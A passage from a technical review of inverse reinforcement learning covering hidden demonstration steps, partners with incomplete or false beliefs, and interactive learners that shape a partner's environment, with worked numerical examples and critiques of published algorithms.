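Dropping the missing steps also discards what can be inferred about them from the visible steps. Bogert and colleagues' later method, HiddenDataEM (2016), uses expectation–maximisation, which alternates between filling the gaps and estimating the reward. According to *A Hierarchical Bayesian model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (2021), the method fills the gaps by using the current reward estimate to calculate the average features of the missing parts, given the visible ones. It then fits a new reward function to the completed averages.

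Expectation–maximisation also works when the learner can never see one aspect of the partner's actions. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of fruit picking, where a robot can watch a worker's hand but cannot see how hard it grips. However, the method may stop at a reward function that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. If the first estimate is poor, the learner uses it to fill in the unseen behaviour, then fits the next estimate to that behaviour and repeats the error.

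Suresh and Doshi work with the sum directly. Their algorithm searches forwards and backwards from the visible frames for plausible ways to fill each gap, then adjusts the reward to increase its posterior probability. It returns the single most probable reward function it finds. A sampler could produce a full posterior by treating the missing steps as further unknowns, alternating between drawing them for the current reward function and drawing a reward function for the completed record.

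Suresh and Doshi compared their method with HiddenDataEM, which they extended to allow for recording errors. On a 4 × 4 grid where trees hid 10 to 40 per cent of a fugitive's movements, their method's policies lost less value, although it ran slightly slower. On the onion task, it was again more accurate and ran more than ten times faster. They then had the robot sort 50 artificial onions using the policy that each method had learned from 12 recordings.

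| Result | Suresh and Doshi | HiddenDataEM |
|---|---|---|
| Blemished onion put in the bin | 23 | 16 |
| Good onion put in the bin | 2 | 10 |
| Good onion left on the table | 18 | 15 |
| Blemished onion left on the table | 7 | 9 |

The robot handled 41 onions correctly with the new method and 31 with the old one. The difference is a little over two standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Most of the gain comes from the robot throwing away fewer good onions. The improvement in catching blemished ones, from 64 to 77 per cent, could easily be due to chance. The two runs also had different numbers of blemished onions, 30 and 25. The methods also differ in their priors and their models of the worker, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from how they handle gaps.

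### Partners with incomplete or false beliefs

Suresh and Doshi assume that the worker sees everything the camera might miss. Choi and Kim study partners who lack information themselves. In their setting, a partially observable Markov decision process, the partner cannot see the state but receives observations that depend on it. The partner keeps a belief b, which gives each state a probability, and updates it after taking action a and observing z:

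b′(s′) ∝ O(z | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s).

Here O(z | s′, a) is the probability that the partner observes z when action a leads to state s′, and the sum runs over the possible previous states. The partner then chooses the action with the highest value given its belief, including the value of any information it might gain from the action.

One test problem has two doors, one with a reward of 10 behind it and the other with a tiger, which counts as −100. The person can listen at a penalty of 1, and hears the tiger on the correct side 85 per cent of the time. After one sound from the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After a second sound from the left, the probability that the tiger is there rises to 0.97 and the expected reward to 6.7, so the person should listen at least twice. A learner that assumed the person knew where the tiger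 was could explain the listening only as a mistake or as something the person enjoys.

To avoid this error, the learner has to reconstruct the person's beliefs. Choi and Kim assume that the learner is given the person's initial belief, the reliability of the sounds, and a record of what the person heard and did. A learner that does not observe the sounds could sum over the possibilities, in the same way as over blocked frames.

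The usual ambiguity about rewards remains even when the learner knows the partner's beliefs. In the tiger problem, the same policy is optimal whether the reward behind the safe door is 10 or 5.68. Choi and Kim also gave their learner the partner's complete policy in five problems. In four of them, the policy it derived from the inferred reward was as good as the partner's. In the fifth, in which a rover chooses which rocks to sample, the derived policy was worse by 13.42 under the true reward, although the two policies were equally good under the inferred reward.

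Choi and Kim's partner starts from a correct description of what it doesn't know. People can also start from a false belief, which may produce the same behaviour as a different preference. Suppose the robot considers only H1 and H3, with equal probability, β is 2, and the person has a one-in-ten chance of having mixed up doors A and B. A person who has mixed them up under H1 walks through B with probability 0.881, the same as a well-informed person under H3. One walk through B raises the probability of H3 to 0.80, compared with 0.88 if the robot ruled out confusion. However many times the person walks through B, the probability of H3 never rises above 0.9, because "wants B" and "wants A but is confused" predict the same walks, and the robot can choose between them only by how common it thinks such confusion is.

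A change in what the person knows can separate the two explanations. If anyone who has mixed up the doors notices after one walk, a person who wants A will usually switch, while a person who wants B will usually go through B again. A second walk through B then raises the probability of H3 to 0.97. If the confusion were permanent, the same two walks would raise it to only 0.89.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) infer beliefs and preferences together in a more realistic setting, where a simulated person walks through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. Their posterior covers the person's initial beliefs, the value of each restaurant, the amount of noise, and a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, which can lead the person to enter a doughnut shop they had planned to walk past.

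In one example, the person walks to a vegetarian cafe by a long route that leads towards a closed noodle shop. They may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. They may instead have avoided the direct route because it passes a doughnut shop and they expected to give in to temptation, or they may have wandered at random. The posterior captures how the person's beliefs and preferences depend on each other. If the person was confident that the noodle shop was open, they probably like noodles a lot, but if they knew it was closed, the walk provides no evidence about whether they like noodles. Evans and colleagues conclude that a few actions often fail to identify a single set of preferences.

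To check whether these inferences were sensible, they asked 40 people to explain this walk and 31 others to explain one that ended at the more distant of two doughnut shops. For both walks, the model gave its highest ratings to the three most common kinds of explanation. People mentioned false beliefs and preferences more often than temptation, and the model also ranked them higher.

In a further test, the inferred preference differed from the most frequent choice. The simulated person went to a doughnut shop twice and to the vegetarian cafe once, but the model assigned a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the cafe, because temptation could explain the doughnut shop visits. Of 50 human judges, 54 per cent agreed, with a stated margin of 7 points, which is compatible with an even split. Agreement with human judges is limited evidence of accuracy, because people may share the model's errors.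 Evans and colleagues list finding another standard as a priority.

Sometimes the partner knows more about the environment than the learner does. *Apprenticeship Learning for Model Parameters of Partially Observable Environments* (Makino et al., 2012) uses the partner's choices to improve the learner's model of the environment. If an expert avoids a corridor that looks like the quickest route, the learner might conclude that something blocks it. This inference requires the partner to act optimally on a correct model, so a partner's false belief would mislead the learner about the environment rather than the reward. *Task-guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (Djeumou, Cubuktepe, Lennon et al., 2021) presents an algorithm that infers rewards while allowing for differences between what the partner and the learner know.

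A partner may also be learning the task while the learner watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies two models of such a partner. In one, the partner's policy gradually approaches an optimal Boltzmann policy, so its later behaviour fits the usual likelihood better. In the other, the partner has "no regret", meaning that its average loss compared with the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero. For each model, the paper proves guarantees for some methods of inferring the reward and shows that other guarantees are impossible.

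The no-regret assumption limits the total loss from mistakes but not when the mistakes happen. Suppose the total loss after T walks is at most √T, and each wrong door adds 1 to the loss. In 10,000 walks, the person can make up to 100 mistakes. If the limit holds after every walk, at most ten of them can fall in the first 100 walks. If it holds only for the full 10,000, all 100 can, and a learner that stopped watching after 100 walks could have seen nothing but mistakes.

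## Demonstrations that respond to the learner's policy

The partners in the earlier sections behave as they would with no learner present. In the setting of Kleine Büning and colleagues, the learner and its partner act in the same environment at the same time, and the partner takes the learner's plans into account. The learner therefore has to allow for its own influence on the partner's behaviour before using that behaviour as evidence about the reward.

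### A game with a shared reward

The setting is a Markov decision process with two agents, a learner and a partner. In state s, the learner takes an action a while the partner takes an action b, and the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, b). Both agents know these probabilities and receive the same reward r(s), but only the partner knows r. The learner never observes a reward, even after acting, so it cannot learn r by trial and error.

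Each episode has three steps:

1. The learner commits to a policy π¹.
2. The partner sees π¹ and responds with a policy π².
3. Both follow their policies until the episode ends, and the learner records the states and both agents' actions.

This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits and the other responds. In Kleine Büning and colleagues' example maze, the learner unlocks doors and the partner moves through it. The learner gains nothing by copying the partner's moves because it has a different job, which it needs to know r to do well. The robot and the person in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also share a reward, but they take turns demonstrating and performing the task.

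### One environment for each commitment

The partner knows the learner's policy but not which action the learner will draw from it at the next step. It therefore plans with an average over the learner's actions:

P_π¹(s′ | s, b) = Σ π¹(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, b),

where the sum runs over a. These averaged dynamics no longer mention the learner's action. The partner faces an ordinary single-agent problem with the same states, reward function and discount factor as before, and with P_π¹ as its transition function. Its optimal action values follow from the usual Bellman equation, and a Boltzmann-rational partner chooses between actions according to these values.

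Kleine Büning and colleagues describe the learner as a designer of environments because its choice of policy determines the problem that the partner will solve. If the learner's actions did not affect the transitions, every policy would give the partner the same problem, and the learner would be back to passive observation.

The example of the hall, with a bench (worth 0.5) and a kitchen (worth 1), shows how much a commitment can change behaviour. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the learner controls the door from the hall to the corridor, opening it at each step with a probability it has announced. A person who tries the door while it is shut stays in the hall. If the learner always opens the door, going right is worth 0.81 and going left 0.45. If the learner opens it one time in ten, going right is worth only 0.9 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.45) = 0.446, because the person will probably still be in the hall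 a step later, when the best option is the bench. A person with β = 5 goes right 86 per cent of the time under the first commitment and 49 per cent under the second, although their preferences are the same.

A learner that ignored its own influence on the person's choices would draw the wrong conclusion. If it knew β and the value of the kitchen, but interpreted the second set of choices as if the door had always been open, it would have to infer a value of about 0.9 for the bench to explain why the person goes left half the time.

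Kleine Büning and colleagues illustrate the same effect with three layouts of a maze with its reward in the top right corner. The partner takes a different path in each layout. Running Bayesian inference on each layout separately produced three different maps of the estimated reward, even though the partner's complete policy was available each time.

### The posterior over several commitments

After t episodes, the learner has a record D_t of the policies it committed to and the trajectories that followed. Write π¹_i for the policy in episode i and τ_i for the trajectory. The probability of the whole record is

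P(D_t | r, β) = Π P(π¹_i | D_{i−1}) × P(τ_i | π¹_i, r, β),

where the product runs over the episodes. The first factor is the probability that the learner picks π¹_i after seeing the earlier record. The second is the probability of the trajectory, which is itself a product over the steps h:

P(τ_i | π¹_i, r, β) = P(s₀) × Π π¹_i(a_h | s_h) × π²(b_h | s_h, π¹_i, r, β) × P(s_{h+1} | s_h, a_h, b_h).

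Only the partner's choices, the π² factors, depend on r and β. Everything else is the same for all candidates and cancels in Bayes' rule, which leaves

P(r, β | D_t) ∝ P(r) P(β) × Π Π [exp(βQ*_i(s_h, b_h)) / Σ exp(βQ*_i(s_h, b′))],

where the products run over episodes and steps, and Q*_i stands for the optimal action values under π¹_i. The formula differs from the passive one only in the subscript i: each trajectory gets its score from the environment in which it took place. Kleine Büning and colleagues add that any other behaviour model with a few unknown parameters could replace the Boltzmann formula.

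The calculation is slower when demonstrations depend on the learner's policy, because the learner has to solve a separate planning problem for each distinct policy it has committed to, and must do so for every candidate reward function. If it draws K samples after each of 30 episodes and never repeats a policy, it solves 465K planning problems, compared with 30K for a learner that always watches the same environment. ValueWalk's method of sampling Q-values and deriving the rewards from them would save only a little, because the Q-values under one learner policy do not give those under the others.

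### Why the learner's choices drop out

The learner picks its policies based on past data, which depend on r, so its policies depend on r too. Suppose the robot in the three-door room opens A and C only after it has seen someone walk through A while A and B were open. It will open A and C more often if H1 is true than if H3 is. But once the robot has updated on that walk, its own choice of doors gives it no further information about r.

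Kleine Büning and colleagues justify the product by stating that the pairs of policies and trajectories from different episodes are independent given r and β. Strictly speaking they aren't, because the learner bases each policy on earlier trajectories. The product requires only a weaker condition, that the partner's responses are independent once the policies are also given. A later paper with the same first author, *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022), states the condition in this form. It lets the learner choose each environment outright and treats the trajectories as independent given the reward function and the environments.

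Statisticians use the same reasoning when they plan each experiment after seeing the results of the last one. The key step, which *Optimal experimental design* (2024) writes as an equation, is that the experimenter's choice of the next design does not change the probability of an unknown parameter given the history. *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Constitutive Model Calibration* (2023) writes the resulting product for a series of experiments on materials and states the assumption that the results are independent given the parameters and the designs.

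The cancellation fails if someone who knows the reward influences the learner's choice. Suppose the person asks the robot to open C, and would do so with probability 0.8 under H2 and 0.1 under H1. The request alone multiplies the odds of H2 against H1 by eight, so a robot that ignored it would waste evidence. *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025) works through a similar case for medical trials, in which a design parameter equals a + b × (treatment effect) + noise. Whenever b is not zero, the design can carry information about the effect.

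It also fails if the learner loses part of its record. If the robot remembers opening A and C in the second episode but has deleted the walk that made it do so, it can recover information about that walk only by working backwards from its choice of doors.

The opposite mistake is to treat the learner's own actions as evidence about the reward when nobody who knows the reward influenced them. Suppose the robot assumes that a well-informed helper would open door A twice as often under H1 as under H3, and interprets its own actions the same way. Opening A ten times would then multiply its odds of H1 over H3 by about a thousand, even though the person has done nothing. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes such "delusions" in sequence models, the kind of program behind large language models, when they choose actions by predicting what comes next. Its remedy is to treat the agent's own actions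 as interventions, so that the agent learns only from their effects.

### The assumption about the partner

The formula also requires the partner's response to depend on earlier episodes in no way except through the learner's current policy:

P(τ_i | D_{i−1}, π¹_i, r, β) = P(τ_i | π¹_i, r, β).

Here r and β are the same in every episode. This assumption fails if the partner grows tired, becomes more skilled, or behaves differently now to influence what the learner does later.

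Even a simple habit violates the product formula's assumption that choices are independent given the reward and the open doors. Suppose the robot opens A and C on two consecutive days, and the person walks through C both times. With β = 2, the second walk through C has a probability of 0.5 under H2 and 0.119 under H1, so the formula multiplies the odds of H2 against H1 by 4.2. But if the person repeats the previous day's door half the time out of habit, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.56, and the second walk should multiply the odds by only 1.3. The formula therefore overstates the evidence from the repeated choice.

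### The second walk in the three-door room

The person first walked through door A when doors A and B were open, which left H1 and H2 tied. The robot now opens A and C, and the person, whose β is still 2, walks through C. The table compares the correct calculation with one that scores this second walk as if all three doors had been open.

| Hypothesis | Before the walk | Probability of C with A and C open | Posterior | Probability of C with all doors open | Resulting posterior |
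|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.468 | 0.119 | 0.174 | 0.107 | 0.181 |
| H2 | 0.468 | 0.500 | 0.728 | 0.468 | 0.795 |
| H3 | 0.063 | 0.500 | 0.099 | 0.107 | 0.024 |

This walk breaks the tie between H1 and H2. Under H2, both open doors are worth 1, so the person takes C half the time, but under H1, taking C is a mistake.

H3 also becomes more probable, rising from 0.063 to 0.099. Under H3 only B has any value, and B is closed, so the person has nothing to gain from either open door and again takes C half the time. The incorrect calculation, which ignores that the robot closed B, lowers H3 to 0.024 because someone who wanted B would probably have gone through it if it had been open.

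This error grows with more data. Suppose H3 is true, the robot opens A and C ten more times, and the person walks through each door five times. The correct calculation makes these walks equally probable under H2 and H3. The incorrect one multiplies the odds of H2 against H3 by about 2.7 million.

The denominator of the Boltzmann formula matters more here than it did for the first walk. It was e² + 1 under every hypothesis when A and B were open, but with A and C open it is e² + 1 under H1, 2e² under H2 and 2 under H3. Kleine Büning and colleagues end their likelihood formula with "proportional to exp(β × the sum of the Q* values)", which omits this denominator. Applied literally to the two walks, that formula would give H1, H2 and H3 posterior probabilities of 0.117, 0.867 and 0.016. Kleine Buening and colleagues include the denominator in their later formula for several environments.

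### Sampling with the simplex walk

For larger problems, Kleine Büning and colleagues approximate the posterior with a Metropolis–Hastings sampler, which they call Algorithm 4. Its prior is uniform over reward functions on the simplex and exponential over β. The learner starts with a random policy, and then repeats these steps in each episode:

1. Commit to the current policy and record the trajectory.
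2. Propose a new reward function next to the current one on a grid that covers the simplex, and a new β from a Gamma distribution that depends on the current β.
3. Score the proposal on all the trajectories so far, each under the policy that prompted it, and accept or reject it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K samples, then calculate the mean reward function and the mean β.
5. Calculate an approximately optimal commitment for these two means and use it in the next episode.

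Step 2 is the "simplex walk". With three doors and a grid spacing of 0.1, it might move from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), shifting 0.1 of the reward from A to B. Kleine Büning and colleagues found it more efficient and robust than proposals such as drawing a whole reward function from a Dirichlet distribution. The last sample from one episode becomes the starting point for the next, so the sampler doesn't have to find the probable region again.

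The grid spacing affects the prior as well as the speed. Under the prior on the continuous simplex, any one of the maze's 392 states almost never holds more than a tenth of the total reward. On a grid with a spacing of 0.01, the probability that some state holds at least a tenth is about 3 × 10⁻⁵. With a spacing of 0.1 it is 1, because the smallest unit is a tenth. A coarse grid therefore favours concentrated rewards like the maze's, which may help the learner, but its prior is no longer close to the uniform prior on the simplex.

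### The acceptance step

The acceptance step that Kleine Büning and colleagues print differs from the standard one. Let p(x) be the prior times the likelihood at x, and g(y | x) the probability density of proposing y from x. The standard rule, which *Large deviation-based tuning schemes for Metropolis-Hastings algorithms* (2024) sets out, accepts a move from x to y with probability

min{1, [p(y) × g(x | y)] / [p(x) × g(y | x)]}.

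The factor g(x | y) is the density of the return move. Algorithm 4 instead divides p by the proposal density each time it makes a proposal, stores the result and compares successive results. If w is the point from which the sampler proposed x, the acceptance probability becomes

min{1, [p(y) × g(x | w)] / [p(x) × g(y | x)]}.

The two rules agree if proposals do not depend on the current position, as in Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's sampler. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods, a survey with some frequent misunderstandings* (2020) explains that the proposal terms cancel from the standard ratio when a proposal is equally likely in both directions. A Gamma proposal that depends on the current β meets neither condition.

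For example, suppose the posterior density is the same at β = 10 and β = 5, the reward function stays fixed, and the Gamma proposal has its mean at the current β and a shape parameter of 4. The standard rule accepts a move from 10 to 5 with probability 0.32. Under the printed rule, the probability is 0.32 if the sampler reached 10 from 5, but 1 if it reached 10 from 9. Because the printed rule's acceptance probability depends on how the sampler reached the current point, the usual proof that the samples follow the posterior does not apply.

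The printed algorithm also carries the last sample's stored score into the next episode without updating it for the new trajectory. If the new trajectory has ten steps, each with a probability of 0.7 under a typical candidate, its likelihood is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03. The scores of the first proposals include this factor but the old sample's score doesn't, so the sampler will reject most proposals until it accepts one. Recalculating the old sample's score would fix this. The program behind the experiments may well handle both steps correctly, and an error in the second would matter little anyway with many samples per episode.

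Averaging r and β separately in step 4 causes a different inaccuracy. In the three-door room, the samples r = (1, 0, 0) with β = 2 and r = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) with β = 5 both imply that the person chooses A over B with probability 0.881. Their means, r = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and β = 3.5, imply a probability of 0.921, so the learner would plan for a more reliable partner than either sample describes. Planning with the mean reward also causes a problem in choosing a commitment, which is discussed with that subject.

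### The maze and the random problems

Kleine Büning and colleagues tested the algorithm in two simulated environments. In the maze, the learner and the partner jointly control a cart that starts in the centre of a 7 × 7 grid. At every step, the learner unlocks two of the four doors around the cart and the partner tries to move it north, east, south or west. If the door in that direction is locked, the cart stays where it is. If it is unlocked, the move succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise the cart goes to a random neighbouring square. The agents collect the three disappearing rewards, worth 1, 2 and 3. The learner has six actions in each of the 392 states, one for each pair of doors, so it has 6³⁹², or about 10³⁰⁵, deterministic policies.

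The maze is not entirely consistent with the game's assumptions. The learner is supposed to know the transition function but not the reward locations. But the state records which rewards remain, and this record changes only at reward locations, so a learner that knew the transition function could deduce the three locations. The uniform prior does not use this information directly, and a learner watching a single layout would also have it.

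The second environment consists of randomly generated decision processes with 200 states and four actions for each agent. Kleine Büning and colleagues drew the transition probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, with limits on how much each agent could affect them, and drew each state's reward independently from a Beta distribution. The discount factor was 0.9 in both environments.

The partner was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, and the learner had to infer β along with the reward. This partner is fairly reliable. If the reward of 3 is one step away, and we ignore slips and the other rewards, trying a locked door first lowers the value from 2.7 to 2.43, so the partner is about 15 times as likely to go straight to the reward as to make this mistake.

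In the learner's units, β is much larger than 10. Scaling the maze's total reward from 24 down to 1 raises β to 240, and flatter versions of the same reward function require an even higher β. An exponential prior with a mean of 10, for instance, would assign a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ to values of 240 or more. The mean of the prior on β could therefore noticeably affect the results when there are few trajectories.

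### Results with a suboptimal partner

Kleine Büning and colleagues compared the interactive learner with one that watches the partner in only one environment. Both learners start with the same kind of randomly chosen policy. The interactive learner changes its policy after each episode, while the other keeps its initial policy and receives new trajectories produced by that policy and the partner's response to it. The researchers measured regret, the value lost compared with the best available commitment. They evaluated the policy the interactive learner played in each episode, and the best policy they could calculate from the other learner's estimated reward function.

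Kleine Büning and colleagues plotted the regret over 30 episodes, averaged over 10 runs. Both learners improved with more trajectories, but the interactive learner improved much more in both the maze and the random problems. Since both learners receive one trajectory per episode, the difference isn't simply due to the amount of data. It supports the conclusion that a trajectory from a new environment is usually more useful than another from the same environment. The researchers also found a similar advantage for a different algorithm when the partner is optimal, which the next section covers.

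Kleine Büning and colleagues attribute the improvement to probing the partner's responses intelligently, but their experiment doesn't test this. Their algorithm chooses the policy that looks best under its current estimates, and the partner's environment changes as a side effect. It never chooses a policy because the response would be informative. A learner that played a new random policy in every episode might have learned as much about the reward, or more, but the experiment didn't include one.

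The environment-design paper by Kleine Buening and colleagues does include a random control. Their learner picks the environment in which it expects its current estimate to perform worst. In one test, it could add obstacles to a maze with three goals and patches of lava, and it saw two trajectories in each maze. After three mazes, it had located all three goals. A learner with randomly placed obstacles had not, and it learned nothing from some of its mazes because the obstacles cut the partner off from every goal. Eight random mazes were not enough even when the area around the start was kept clear, because the partner's best route usually led to the same goal.

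They also ran larger tests with a non-Bayesian learner, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to distinguish the partner's behaviour from its own. Each learner received 50 trajectories, and they then tested whether its inferred reward function produced good policies in ten new environments. A score of 0 represents a random policy and 100 represents the partner's level. Hopper, HalfCheetah and Swimmer are simulated robots whose bodies and gravity varied between environments.

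| Task | Selected environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 |

For Hopper and HalfCheetah, randomly varying the environment produced the whole improvement over using a single one, and careful selection added nothing. In the continuous maze, random variation made almost no difference, and selection accounted for the improvement. The interactive learner of 2022 uses neither of these selection methods, so the table does not show whether variety or selection explains its results.

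The 2022 comparison may also overstate the interactive learner's advantage because the fixed environment was random. Someone collecting demonstrations in only one environment would normally avoid a maze whose doors had been unlocked arbitrarily, since many of its squares might be hard to reach. It is also unclear from the experiment's description whether the fixed-environment learner allowed for the partner's mistakes when it calculated its final policy, as the interactive learner did. If it didn't, some of its extra regret came from worse planning rather than a worse estimate of the reward.

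Regret is also an indirect measure of how well a learner knows the reward. In the three-door room, a robot that always opens A and B would incur little regret from confusing H1 with H2, so low regret would not show that it had told them apart. The partners in both environments were simulated, followed the Boltzmann model exactly, and knew the learner's whole policy in advance. A person would have to learn the policy for all 392 states of the maze before making the first move. The learner also has unusual power over the partner's options in the maze, because it closes two of the four doors at every step. A learner with less influence could not vary the partner's environment nearly as much.

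## Which learner policies reveal the reward

In the three-door room, the robot's choice of which doors to open limits what it can learn. If it opens A and B, the person's choice is equally probable under H1 and H2, so no number of walks will distinguish them. If it opens A and C and β is 2, the person takes C with probability 0.5 under H2 and 0.119 under H1. When H2 is true, each walk adds an average of 0.43 to the natural logarithm of the odds of H2 against H1. This average is the KL divergence between the two predictions, measured in nats. Starting from equal odds, the robot needs about eleven walks to reach a hundred to one. When H1 is true, the same doors give an average of 0.33 nats per walk in favour of H1.

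Larger problems have too many commitments to compare by hand. The most informative one depends on the reward the learner is trying to find and on whether the partner is optimal or noisy.

### Constraints from an optimal partner

Kleine Büning and colleagues begin with an optimal partner and full information. They call a reward function feasible if the partner's response is optimal under it. Once the learner has committed, the partner faces an ordinary single-agent problem, so Ng and Russell's inequalities apply with the learner's policy built into the transitions:

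(P_π¹,π² − P_π¹,b)(I − γP_π¹,π²)⁻¹r ≥ 0

in every state and for every partner action b. Here P_π¹,π² contains the transition probabilities when both agents follow their policies, and P_π¹,b those when the partner takes action b instead. Each episode adds a set of inequalities, and a reward function stays feasible only if it satisfies all of them.

When A and C are open in the three-door room and an optimal person takes C, the robot learns that C is worth at least as much as A, which rules out H1. But under H2 the two doors are worth the same, so the person could break the tie by taking A, and then the robot could not rule out either hypothesis.

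### A single commitment that identifies the reward

In their Theorem 2, Kleine Büning and colleagues assume that the partner is optimal and that the learner can give it any transition probabilities. They prove that for every reward function there is a commitment with a response that is optimal only under that reward function, apart from changes of scale and added constants.

As a small example of the construction, suppose a person moves between rooms A, B and C forever by pressing one of two buttons at each step, and the robot decides where the buttons lead. The true rewards are those of H1, so being in A is worth 1 and being in B or C is worth 0. Button 1 always leads to each room with probability 1/3.

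| Current room | Where button 2 leads | What pressing button 1 shows |
|---|---|---|
| A | A (1/3) or C (2/3) | r(B) ≥ r(C) |
| B | A (1/3) or B (2/3) | r(C) ≥ r(B) |
| C | B (1/2) or C (1/2) | r(A) ≥ average of r(B) and r(C) |

The last column assumes that the person presses button 1 in every room. The rows for A and B together imply r(B) = r(C), and the row for C then gives r(A) ≥ r(B). This leaves only rescaled and shifted versions of (1, 0, 0), along with the constant reward, which no observation can rule out.

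With N states, one action again leads to a uniformly random state. In N − 1 of the states, the other action leads to a different mixture of states with the same expected reward as the uniform mixture under the true reward function. By construction, the differences between these mixtures and the uniform one add up to zero. The N − 1 inequalities can then all hold only if they are equalities, which determines the reward function up to a constant and a positive or negative scale. In the last state, the other action leads more often to states with low rewards, and the partner's refusal to take it determines the sign of the scale.

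### Ties and the need for a guess

The proof assumes that the partner chooses the first action in every state, but the construction makes the partner indifferent in all but one. In the example, the person has no reason to prefer either button in rooms A and B. If they press button 2 in A and button 1 in B, both choices show only that C is worth at least as much as B, and H2 remains feasible. If they press the same button in both rooms, the reward is identified. A person who breaks ties by flipping a coin would do this half the time. With N states, the probability that such a person's choices identify the reward is 1/2^(N−2), or one in 256 for ten states.

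The theorem is still correct, since it claims only that a suitable optimal response exists, but the learner cannot make the partner choose it. Ties would not be a problem if the partner randomised afresh on every visit and the learner saw the probabilities, because using both buttons in the same room would reveal that the partner was indifferent.

With three or more states, the learner cannot identify the reward exactly without ties. If an optimal partner strictly prefers its action in every state, a small enough change to any reward leaves those preferences intact, so other reward functions remain feasible. The learner can still avoid ties and identify the reward to any desired accuracy by making button 1 slightly better in every room.

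The larger difficulty is that the learner must know the reward function to build the commitment, because the mixtures must have equal value under it. Kleine Büning and colleagues therefore present the result as a way to check a guess. The learner plays the commitment built for a guessed reward function and tests whether only rescaled and shifted versions of the guess remain feasible. If so, the guess is right, because the true reward function is always feasible. They conclude that a guess that fails this test is wrong, but a correct guess also fails when the partner breaks ties unhelpfully.

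Kleine Büning and colleagues acknowledge that complete control of the transitions is a very strong assumption. In their maze, the learner can only unlock doors between neighbouring squares and cannot send the cart to a random square. They measure the learner's influence as the largest change it can make to the next state's probabilities by switching its action while the state and the partner's action stay fixed. This change is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so it ranges from 0 to 2. A learner with influence 0 is a passive observer. If the partner's influence is 0, its actions reveal nothing about the reward.

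Between these extremes the measure is less useful, because it records only the largest effect. A robot has an influence of 2 whether it can lock one door in a large building or every door.

### Learning without complete control

A learner often doesn't need the exact reward function, since others may lead to the same policy. Algorithm 1 of Kleine Büning and colleagues relies on this. After a first arbitrary policy, each episode has four steps:

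1. Commit to the current policy and observe the partner's complete response.
2. Add the new inequalities to the old ones.
3. Draw a random vector c and use linear programming to find the feasible reward function on the simplex with the largest c·r. If this is the constant reward, draw again.
4. Calculate an optimal pair of policies for that reward function, and commit to the learner's half in the next episode.

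The average regret per episode provably converges to zero if the partner breaks ties at random and mistakes can be exposed. Mistakes can be exposed if, whenever a guessed reward function leads to a pair of policies that is suboptimal under the true reward, some response that is optimal under the true reward is suboptimal under the guess. The proof uses the fact that, for any commitment, the possible reward functions fall into finitely many groups, with all the functions in a group making the same responses optimal. Each time the learner plays a suboptimal commitment, the partner's response has a positive probability of eliminating the whole group that contains the guess.

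The second condition can fail even in the three-door room. Suppose the true values are (0.3, 0, 0.7) and the robot has already seen an optimal person choose from every pair of doors, so it knows that r(C) ≥ r(A) ≥ r(B). Linear programming returns a corner of the feasible set, which may be (0.5, 0, 0.5). Under this guess every pair of doors is equally good, so the robot may open A and B, which loses 0.4. The person walks through A, as the guess predicts, so the robot can repeat the mistake. A guess from the interior of the feasible set would rank C strictly first, and the robot would always open it.

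In the maze and the random problems, Algorithm 1's regret fell notably over the episodes. After a few episodes, it was well below the regret of Ng and Russell's margin method, which used only the response to the first policy. Repeating that policy would have added almost no information, because an optimal partner's complete response changes only where there are ties. The results are averages of five runs. The methods also differ in how they choose among feasible reward functions, so the new environments may not explain the whole gap.

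### What noisy partners reveal

An optimal partner's choices give inequalities, whereas the choice probabilities of a noisy partner give equations, because they show how large its preferences are. Cao and colleagues work out how far these equations go for a partner with entropy regularisation, the model behind maximum-entropy methods. If the learner knows the partner's complete policy and the amount of randomness λ, then

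r(s, a) = λ ln π²(a | s) + V(s) − γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

But V, the value of each state to the partner, can be any function, and for every choice of V the formula gives a reward function that produces exactly the observed policy. With N states and k actions, there are Nk rewards but only N(k − 1) independent probabilities, which leaves N unknowns. If every state-action pair in the maze had its own reward, there would be 1,568 rewards, 1,176 independent probabilities and 392 unknowns. The same argument works for a Boltzmann partner with a known β if we replace λ with 1/β and divide each probability by that of the most likely action in the same state.

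A second environment usually provides the missing equations if it differs enough from the first. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition through reward shaping, which adds a term to the reward without changing behaviour in one environment. The reward cannot be identified if different shaping terms in the two environments can lead to the same reward function. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three environments.

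If rewards depend only on the state, as in the game of Kleine Büning and colleagues, one environment can be enough to identify the reward. Call two states linked if the partner can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. Cao and colleagues prove that with deterministic transitions, the complete policy identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if all states are linked.

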